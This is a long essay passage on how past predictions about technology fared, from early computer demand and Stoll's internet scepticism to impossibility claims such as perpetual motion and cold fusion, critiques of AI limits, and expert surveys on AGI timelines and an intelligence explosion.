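Other people did think that a handful of computers would be enough. According to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015), Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought in 1946 that it was "very possible" that one machine could solve all the problems the whole country would give it. Turing was designing that machine at the laboratory. His employers wanted a national calculating service, but he wanted to build "a brain", according to Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. In his 1945 proposal, Turing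 had already suggested that computers would play "very good chess".

Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, asked the physicist Douglas Hartree for his opinion of the new digital machines. Hartree had more experience than anyone in England with the differential analyser, an earlier kind of calculating machine. He told Bowden that the three digital machines then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden told this story in a 1969 lecture, transcribed in *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008). He was recalling the conversation 18 years later, but he added that Hartree used to tell the story against himself.

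Hartree was open to new uses for computers. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Douglas Hartree*, he had introduced the catering company Lyons to the Cambridge team, which led to LEO, the first computer used for business. He may have been thinking only of scientific work when he spoke to Bowden.

His estimate also made some sense. Suppose a person with a desk calculator takes ten seconds to multiply two long numbers and a computer takes two milliseconds. One computer can then multiply as fast as 5,000 people, and three can multiply as fast as 15,000. That may well have been enough for all the scientific calculation people then did in Britain. But people hadn't been doing calculations that would have taken too long by hand, such as simulating the next day's weather. Once a calculation cost a few pence instead of a week's wages, they found many more uses for calculation.

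The American computer designer Howard Aiken is also famous for saying that a few machines would be enough. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two would do, but he meant only for one special kind of use.

People also quote Aiken's remark from the mid-1950s that it would be "the most amazing coincidence" if a machine for solving differential equations and a machine for department-store bills had the same basic logic. Cook (2021) explains in *Differential Equations and Department Stores* that Aiken was talking about what was practical, though the remark sounds ignorant because Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any step-by-step calculation. Scientists needed a lot of processing on a little data, and businesses needed the reverse. Aiken's view was reasonable for several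 years, since IBM sold separate machines for the two purposes until it announced its System/360 range in 1964.

### A computer in the home

Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly told a 1977 meeting of the World Future Society that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traced the saying to a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes. The collection's editors had heard it in 1982 from David Ahl, who had once tried to persuade DEC to sell personal computers. Shapiro looked for a record of the remark from 1977 and found none.

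The 1984 book misspelled Olsen's name as "Olson". *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, a more recent list, does the same and also includes the prediction about five computers attributed to Watson. The list's only sources are four other collections of predictions.

Snopes argues that Olsen was objecting to the idea, then common in science fiction, of a central computer that ran the whole house. Olsen gave this explanation himself in 2000. He said that nobody who took food from the refrigerator at night would want to report it to a computer that planned the meals, and that his own family had used computers at home for years. But in Ahl's account, printed in 1984, Olsen made the remark at a DEC meeting where Ahl had just proposed selling personal computers, which would make it a judgement on the product that later sold in huge numbers. Both men had reasons to remember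 the episode as they did, and no record from the time has turned up to settle it.

O'Toole also found what appears to be a 1983 interview in Business Week, though he had seen only a search extract. In the interview, Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because people in an office want to share files. He was right that they wanted to, but he assumed that personal computers would stay unconnected, and office networks soon connected them.

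### Stoll and Metcalfe on the internet

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had tracked down a hacker in the 1980s, attacked the excitement about the internet in Newsweek on 27 February 1995. He had been online for two decades. Some of his claims have held up much better than others.

| Stoll's claim in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Mostly failed |
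| People won't soon buy books and newspapers over the internet | Failed |
| Reading a book on a screen is an unpleasant chore | Partly held, since most readers still buy print |
| The internet lacks salespeople and a safe way to pay, so it won't replace shops | Failed as a dismissal of online shopping, but shops survive |
| Finding the date of a battle online takes 15 minutes | True then, but search engines soon fixed it |
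| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Held |
| No computer network will change the way government works | Mostly failed for routine business such as tax returns |
| When anyone can post, harassment and anonymous threats follow | Held |

The Pew Research Center estimates that US weekday newspaper circulation fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022. Amazon began selling books online less than five months after Stoll's essay appeared. But Nicholas Negroponte, whose enthusiasm for electronic books Stoll had mocked, was also wrong when he predicted in 2010 that physical books would be dead within five years. According to Quartz, print is still the dominant format in every major market.

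Stoll's failed claims mostly relied on faults that engineers could fix, such as slow connections, poor search and unsafe payments. His claims about teachers and harassment relied on how people behave, which changed much less. He later admitted his mistakes graciously.

Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office. In December 1995 he wrote in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Unlike Stoll, who thought the internet had little to offer most people, Metcalfe thought so many people would use it that the equipment couldn't cope.

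One serious failure came in August 1996, when America Online went down for 19 hours and cut off about six million members. Metcalfe measured outages in lost user-hours and called a billion of them a "gigalapse". Even if every member had wanted to be online the whole time, the outage would have amounted to about 114 million lost user-hours, roughly a ninth of a gigalapse. The internet did not collapse that year. At a World Wide Web conference in 1997, Metcalfe kept a promise to eat his words by blending his column and drinking it.

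Metcalfe made a testable claim about a real problem, but he underestimated how quickly companies would add capacity once congestion made it worth paying for. Arguments that bottlenecks will limit AI research could fail in the same way.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the growth of possibilities

Hubert Dreyfus examined early AI for the RAND Corporation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Leading researchers had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that their programs still played badly, and that one had lost to a ten-year-old novice. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which delighted his opponents in AI.

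Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that no computer could play decent chess. That was fair, but he had also argued that the methods of the time faced a limit. He said that a good player notices a promising part of the board without checking every alternative, while a program had to work through possibilities that multiply too quickly. He doubted that anyone could turn this ability to notice into explicit rules.

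Machines got around the limit in two ways. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, without having to play like a person. AlphaGo Zero's neural network later learned to pick out promising moves without anyone writing rules for how to do it, which is much closer to what Dreyfus thought programs lacked.

The mathematician James Lighthill made a broader version of the argument in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He found useful work in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the attempt to build general-purpose robots that would connect the two. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine facts as a program stores more of them. He thought programs succeeded when people had supplied detailed knowledge of a particular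 problem. Public funding for British AI research fell sharply after the report.

Chess shows the argument's strength and its weakness. If a player has about 35 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means checking 35¹⁰ positions. At a million positions a second, that takes 87 years. But a program can skip a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it has already checked. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and with the moves in the best order it reduces the work to about 2 × 35⁵ positions, which take less than two minutes. The number of positions still grows exponentially, so a program can't search to the end of the game, but it can play well without doing so.

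John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Lighthill's 1973 report that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Lighthill was right that the programs of his day couldn't cope with large amounts of general knowledge, and they improved much more slowly than their builders had hoped. But his argument doesn't show that every method must fail. Language models now draw on far more general knowledge than any program he examined, without searching through all the ways to combine it.

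### What language models would never do

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this.

ChatGPT could answer the question correctly by 2023, and chatbots did so routinely in 2025. The early versions of ChatGPT tested LeCun's claim about text, but many newer models don't because they also learn from images. He was probably right that hardly anyone writes down this fact about tables. But people write about coffee spilling when somebody bumps a desk and about luggage travelling with a train, and a model can learn the general pattern from many such descriptions.

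In a talk in March 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to think that language models were "doomed". A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

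In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary language, and such models can reason for many thousands of tokens before they answer. The formula is correct if every mistake is permanent, but these models can notice and correct mistakes. If a model corrects 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from one in 1,000 tokens to one in 100,000, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct.

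LeCun also said that such models could not be made factual. That prediction has held up better, since language models still sometimes produce false statements that sound confident.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made the narrower claim that language models can't plan or check their own work by themselves. Their evidence included Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand has to restack blocks in a given order. Models did much worse when the researchers renamed the puzzle's actions, which suggested that the models were relying on familiar wording.

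That September his team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, while earlier models had solved at most about 5% of the disguised ones. It solved fewer than a quarter of the puzzles needing at least 20 steps. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, though GPT-5 still did worse when they disguised the tasks.

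Kambhampati could answer that reasoning models are a different kind of system, and his team gave them a separate name. If so, his claim may still hold, but it no longer limits what AI companies can build. His advice to pair language models with programs that check their plans was sensible.

One of LeCun's larger claims has not been refuted. In March 2025 he said that simply scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Even Patel accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. But nobody is testing LeCun's claim directly, because companies that scale up language models also add images, training on tasks with checkable answers, and tools for running code. If such a system matched people at everything, LeCun could reasonably say that it was no longer just a larger language model. His prediction might then be true but tell us very little about when human-level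 AI will arrive.

### What the doubters took for granted

Darwin and Hartree took existing demand as a guide to future demand, even though cheaper computing would change what people wanted to calculate. Business Week recalled in 1963 an opinion from around 1950 that eight or ten "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone. That opinion rested on the same mistake, and on the assumption that computers would stay enormous and expensive. Lighthill, and LeCun in his 2023 talk, identified real weaknesses in the methods they examined, but were too ready to assume that later methods would share them.

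It doesn't follow that every weakness will go away. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that neither "that doesn't work" nor "people always say that" predicts anything about a new technology. Both sides need a theory of why it will or won't improve. Hartree would have needed a reason to think that cheap calculation would create no new uses, and LeCun needed a reason, for his formula, to think that models couldn't learn to correct themselves. Someone who argues that a shortage of experiments will prevent an intelligence explosion likewise needs a reason to think that AI can't learn much more from each experiment, and someone who expects an explosion has to explain how AI would learn that much more.

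## Impossibility claims that held, and promised machines that never came

Lists of bad predictions rarely include people who correctly called something impossible, and they leave out most of the inventions that experts promised but nobody delivered. These cases are as necessary for learning from past predictions as the stories about Newcomb and Rutherford.

### The Paris Academy's ban

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Jacob found in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (2005) that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686. A claim by La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, that π was 256/81, or about 3.16, finally prompted this decision. His calculation treated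 the square root of a number as one eighth of it. The Academy also stopped examining attempts to trisect an angle and to build perpetual motion machines.

The Academy published four reasons for refusing to look at circle squarings. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had each given a proof that a related problem was impossible, which suggested that this one was too. Seventy years of experience had shown that criticism didn't persuade the authors. Many people believed that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and the Academy wanted to end the rumour. It also said that the obsession had ruined families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated this danger, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably. But one of them, a doctor from Lyon named Jacques Mathulon, offered nearly 3,000 gold coins to anyone who could refute him, and a court made him pay. The ban didn't end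 the rumour about rewards, and Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* reported in 1852 that many Americans still believed it.

None of these reasons proved that squaring the circle was impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had shown in the 1760s that π is not a fraction, but neither is √2, which is easy to construct as the diagonal of a square. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel showed that a ruler and compasses can produce only lengths that solve certain polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann completed the proof in 1882 by showing that π doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Wantzel also showed that some angles can't be trisected with a ruler and compasses. Trisecting 60°, for example, requires a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, which these tools can't produce.

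The theorems apply only to these tools. The ancient Greeks knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that had two marks on it. Engineers don't need to square the circle exactly. If they use 355/113 for π, the error in the circumference of a circle one kilometre across is about a quarter of a millimetre.

### Machines that run for ever

A popular design for a perpetual motion machine was a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the way down, giving the falling weights more leverage. But more of the weights are on the rising side at any moment, and Ripley and Dana explain in *Perpetual Motion* that the two effects cancel exactly. Such designs attracted serious scientists, including Robert Boyle and Johann Bernoulli. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine*, the Academy stopped accepting such designs because they had all failed.

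In the sixteenth century, the engineer Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise. He imagined a loop of evenly spaced balls hanging over two slopes of the same height but different lengths. If the balls on one slope pulled harder, the loop would move. But each ball would take the place of the next, so the arrangement would stay the same and the loop would turn for ever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the pulls must balance. A slope twice as long holds twice as many balls, so each ball must pull half as hard along the slope, which is correct.

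In the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which means that no machine can deliver more energy than it receives. Bowler and Morus (2020) note that Hermann von Helmholtz named interest in perpetual motion as one of the driving forces behind the discovery. The law gave a much better reason for the Academy's policy than the Academy had in 1775, because no number of failed wheels can rule out designs that nobody has thought of yet, and conservation of energy does.

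### Signals faster than light

Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) gives a strong reason to think that nobody will ever send a signal faster than light. Suppose a signal travels at speed u and takes a time t to arrive. An observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures the time between sending and arrival as

t(1 − uv/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If the signal travels at 2c and the observer at 0.6c, the answer is −0.25t, so for this observer the signal arrives before anyone sends it. Two people moving apart could use such signals to receive an answer before asking the question. Relativity alone doesn't forbid this, but physicists have very good reasons to believe that effects don't come before their causes.

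In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported an apparent exception. Neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, seemed to travel 730 kilometres in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would take. Physicists were sceptical, partly because neutrinos and light from a supernova seen in 1987 had arrived within hours of each other after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. The OPERA team then found a badly connected optical cable in its timing system, and new measurements in 2012 agreed with the speed of light.

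In the early 1980s Nick Herbert proposed a faster-than-light telegraph that relied on copying one of a pair of linked quantum particles. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so the telegraph could not work. In Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?*, an informal survey at leading American universities, about nine in ten physics professors thought people would probably never travel between the stars faster than light.

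### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water so that a piece of palladium absorbed the water's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said this released more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

Physicists objected that deuterium nuclei repel each other too strongly to fuse at a useful rate in a jar. About half of all deuterium fusions also release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who spent a few hours beside the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, which suggested that their apparatus was not producing neutrons at that rate. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found no extra heat, and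 a panel for the US Department of Energy decided in November 1989 that the evidence was not convincing. A second review reached much the same conclusion in 2004.

Japan's government funded several more years of cold fusion research in the 1990s without confirming the effect. Google funded about 30 researchers from 2015, and in 2019 they reported in Nature that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. The US government gave eight teams $10 million in 2023 to study it. In 2025 some of the researchers from the Google project reported that loading palladium with extra deuterium raised its fusion rate by about 15%, but only while they were bombarding it with fast deuterium ions. Their device used vastly more energy than it produced.

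No law of nature forbids fusion at low temperatures. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley saw it happen when a muon, a short-lived heavy relative of the electron, pulled two nuclei together. But making muons takes more energy than the fusions release. The case against Fleischmann and Pons therefore depends on the missing neutrons and more than thirty years of failed replications. That makes it a little weaker than the case against perpetual motion, but still strong enough that few physicists expect it to be overturned.

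### Gold from other metals

By the late eighteenth century, chemists had correctly concluded that gold was an element, which no chemical reaction could create. A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and involves a few electronvolts per atom. Turning one element into another means changing the number of protons in the nucleus, which usually involves millions of electronvolts per atom.

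A mercury atom has 80 protons, one more than a gold atom. In 1941 three physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. CERN's ALICE collaboration reported in 2025 that near misses between lead nuclei had produced about 86 billion gold nuclei from 2015 to 2018. Together, these nuclei weigh 29 trillionths of a gram. At that rate, making an ounce would take about a trillion times as long.

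A chemist who said in 1850 that nobody would ever turn lead into gold was therefore right that chemical reactions can't do it, but wrong that it can't be done, because nuclear reactions can. The prediction has held in practice so far, since nobody sells gold made this way. In 2025 the company Marathon Fusion proposed using neutrons from a fusion power station to make gold from mercury by the tonne. If that worked, the prediction would fail in practice too, but nobody has built a fusion power station yet.

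### Smalley and Drexler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where a design required. Some could build copies of themselves. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

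Drexler replied that he had never proposed holding every atom separately. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule by a kind of handle and press it against the chosen spot. He also pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in cells by following genetic instructions and have no such fingers. In an exchange in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystals of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't work in water. Drexler said they would work dry and guide each reaction by positioning the molecules.

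Smalley's argument about fingers rules out only a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow instructions, but not that one could build nearly anything. Smalley's question about chemistry was the better objection, and experiments have answered only a small part of it. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single atoms from a silicon surface and put them back. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a small artificial molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a ribosome does.

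A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines could achieve. That still seems right. Forty years after Drexler's book, no one has built a general-purpose assembler or proved that one is impossible.

### Fusion power

Many failed promises date from the decades after the Second World War. In Gelman's *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Mark Palko suggests that a long run of success made people think rapid progress would continue. In 1964, for example, the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to put an artificial heart into a patient by the end of the decade. Engineers had gone from the atomic bomb to a submarine reactor in only about ten years, so it seemed natural to expect a similar path from the hydrogen bomb to fusion power.

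The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion "within the next two decades". The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees and stay hot long enough for fusion to replace the heat it loses. But the hot gas kept escaping the magnetic fields meant to contain it, in ways early designers hadn't foreseen. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved controlled fusion. They withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the machine's neutrons came from another process.

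Money was another obstacle. American planners estimated in 1976 that a demonstration power station could be ready by about 1990 with the largest budget they could usefully spend, and that at roughly the existing level of funding it might never come. Governments did not provide the larger budget, but progress has continued. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a capsule of fuel after firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor in France, was originally due to start in 2016, but under its 2024 schedule it won't start research until 2034 or use its full-power fuel until 2039.

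Bhabha's prediction about fusion power was off by at least half a century, but physicists haven't concluded that it is impossible. Only 8% of the professors whom Do the Math surveyed thought fusion would probably never power society. The median answer in the survey was that it would happen within 500 years.

Some promised advances do come eventually. A commenter on Gelman's post complained in 2018 that researchers had known the cause of sickle-cell disease for over 60 years and still had no cure. American regulators approved two gene therapies for it in December 2023.

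### Flying cars

Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combination of aeroplane and motorcar was coming. Moulton Taylor flew one, the Aerocar, which had removable wings, in 1949, and the US government certified it in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many, and he built only about six Aerocars.

A flying car carries some equipment that it needs only on the road and some that it needs only in the air. One that takes off vertically needs no runway, but it uses a lot of power. A one-tonne machine with ten square metres of rotor area needs at least about 200 kilowatts to hover, roughly ten times what an ordinary car uses at motorway speed. Ordinary drivers would also need to learn to fly, and somebody would have to keep thousands of them from colliding over a city.

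Gelman doubts that experts seriously expected flying cars for everyone, since these problems were always fairly obvious. He may be right, and if so, the flying car is better evidence about popular magazines than about expert forecasts. Physicists remain divided on whether flying machines will replace cars. In Do the Math's survey, 60% of professors thought they probably never would, while the median student expected it within 500 years.

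### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky said he had been misquoted.

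Both predictions failed, partly because computers were too slow. The fastest computer of 1965 performed about three million operations a second. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than 300 million times as many. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be about a thousand times faster after Simon's twenty years and would take about 57 years to close the gap. Even if the estimate were a thousand times lower, computers in 1985 would still have been too slow.

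Researchers also underestimated how hard it would be for computers to do things people find easy. A commenter on Gelman's post recalls the story that Minsky told a student to solve computer vision over a summer. Seymour Papert did organise a summer vision project at Minsky's laboratory in 1966. Programs didn't match people even at sorting photographs into categories until about 2015, and they did it by learning from more than a million labelled pictures, which nobody had in 1966.

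Simon's economic predictions in the same book were more careful than his dates. He expected people to keep their advantage over machines longest in work that requires moving around and handling things in rough, irregular surroundings. That has held up well, since AI systems now write software but can't reliably do a plumber's work.

### Laws, missing methods and slow tests

Impossibility claims that rest on a well-tested law have generally held, as long as the law covered the machine in question. Any perpetual motion machine would have to violate the conservation of energy. Bickerton relied on the same law, but wrongly assumed that a rocket's fuel has to escape with its cargo. The law that elements never change held throughout chemistry but failed once physicists could alter atomic nuclei.

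Claims that rest on the lack of a known method have done worse, as Newcomb's did, but some have held. The Academy's 1775 judgement on squaring the circle rested mostly on failed attempts. La Frainaye's failure was hardly evidence, since he didn't know what a square root was. The failure of excellent mathematicians over two thousand years was much stronger evidence. The lack of a method is therefore better evidence when many capable people have looked for one in different ways.

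Most arguments against an intelligence explosion are closer to Smalley's than to Stevin's. The energy needed to erase a bit sets a firm limit, but that limit allows machines far more powerful than today's. The claim that AI can't choose good experiments without human help rests only on the fact that nobody has yet found a way to build one that can. Researchers have worked seriously on that problem for only a few years, so their failure so far is weak evidence that no method exists.

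An intelligence explosion could also be possible but never happen. The Aerocar was stopped by a lack of customers, but that is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion, because AI companies already want faster research and use AI to get it. Fusion is a more worrying comparison for people who expect an explosion soon. Fusion researchers had money and talent, but they needed new machines to test many of their ideas, and each large machine took years or decades to build. AI researchers can test most of their ideas much faster, though perhaps not the most important ones.

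## Expert surveys and scored collections of forecasts

Because of the selection effect, famous failures such as Newcomb's can't show how often predictions fail. Surveys that put the same question to many experts avoid this problem, as do studies that score every forecast on an old list.

### When AI researchers expect human-level machines

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecasts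 reach a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Answers (response rate) | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 and analysed only 1,580 of the answers, because some respondents had been invited by mistake.

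Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected machines to take 56 years longer to master every occupation than to master every task. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and couldn't explain it. They also found that people who named a year for a given probability expected machines to master every task in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected it to take 34.

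A forecast that shifts by decades when the question is reworded is a poor guide to the actual date. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The forecast date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. These biases would probably push the forecast dates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

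A higher response rate wouldn't necessarily help. About 31% of the people invited answered *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. But *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that roughly 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's organisers had run.

### Whether they expect an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also gave some participants a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. In this version, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. These participants chose one of five answers for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

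*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full results for 2016, when 232 people answered.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The median answer was "41–60%", or about even odds, and it was the same in 2022 and 2023. In 2016, only about a fifth of researchers chose that answer, and more of the rest leaned against the argument than for it.

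The question can't show how many researchers consider an intelligence explosion impossible, because someone who gave it no chance had to choose the same answer as someone who gave it a 19% chance. A tenfold speedup also would not necessarily produce machines far beyond human ability.

Researchers also estimated how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines could do every task. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30. The 2023 medians for the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher didn't expect a rapid explosion but took the possibility seriously.

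These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date for machines that could do every task moved 14 years earlier. Recent progress seems to have changed researchers' views on when such machines will arrive, but not on how fast progress will be afterwards. The 2024 answers might differ, but even they predate most of the evidence about AI doing AI research.

### Panels, interviews and a small poll

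The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts and a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

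This definition leaves out most physical work, so AGI should arrive before machines that can do every task. But the panel's date is eight years later than the one AI Impacts got from researchers in 2024. The two groups consist of different people, and the questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison mainly shows how imprecise all these dates are.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI agents to get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development, until they could work as developers on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next, and researchers at universities were more sceptical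 of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and the interviewers chose the 25 people for their prominence, so the sample can't represent the whole field. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI systems achieved certain results. This is a good way to find out which evidence would change people's minds, but 18 people is a very small group.

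Few surveys let people answer that something can't happen, but a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 did. Its fairly demanding definition of recursive self-improvement was a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought such systems already existed, and only 2.9% (three people) thought there would never be any. Another 3.9% (four people) thought that AGI couldn't be built. Even if Cybernews had chosen its participants at random, the true share who say "never" could be as high as 8%. That would still be a small minority, but the question was about self-improvement, not an intelligence explosion.

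### How recent forecasts about AI turned out

Many forecasts about AI benchmarks can already be scored, unlike forecasts for 2047. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score as of June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. Their forecast for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was also too low, but by much less.

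A larger test began in 2022, when superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute checked their short-term predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Three of the predictions were about the best scores AI would reach by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuALITY. The institute reports that AI specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the specialists' 8.6%.

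Both groups therefore expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, did worse. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but that assumption fails when change is fast. Still, someone who gives an event a 2.3% chance thinks it is possible, as Fermi did when he gave 10%.

Most experts in a study of AI and biological risk thought that AI wouldn't reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. It concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

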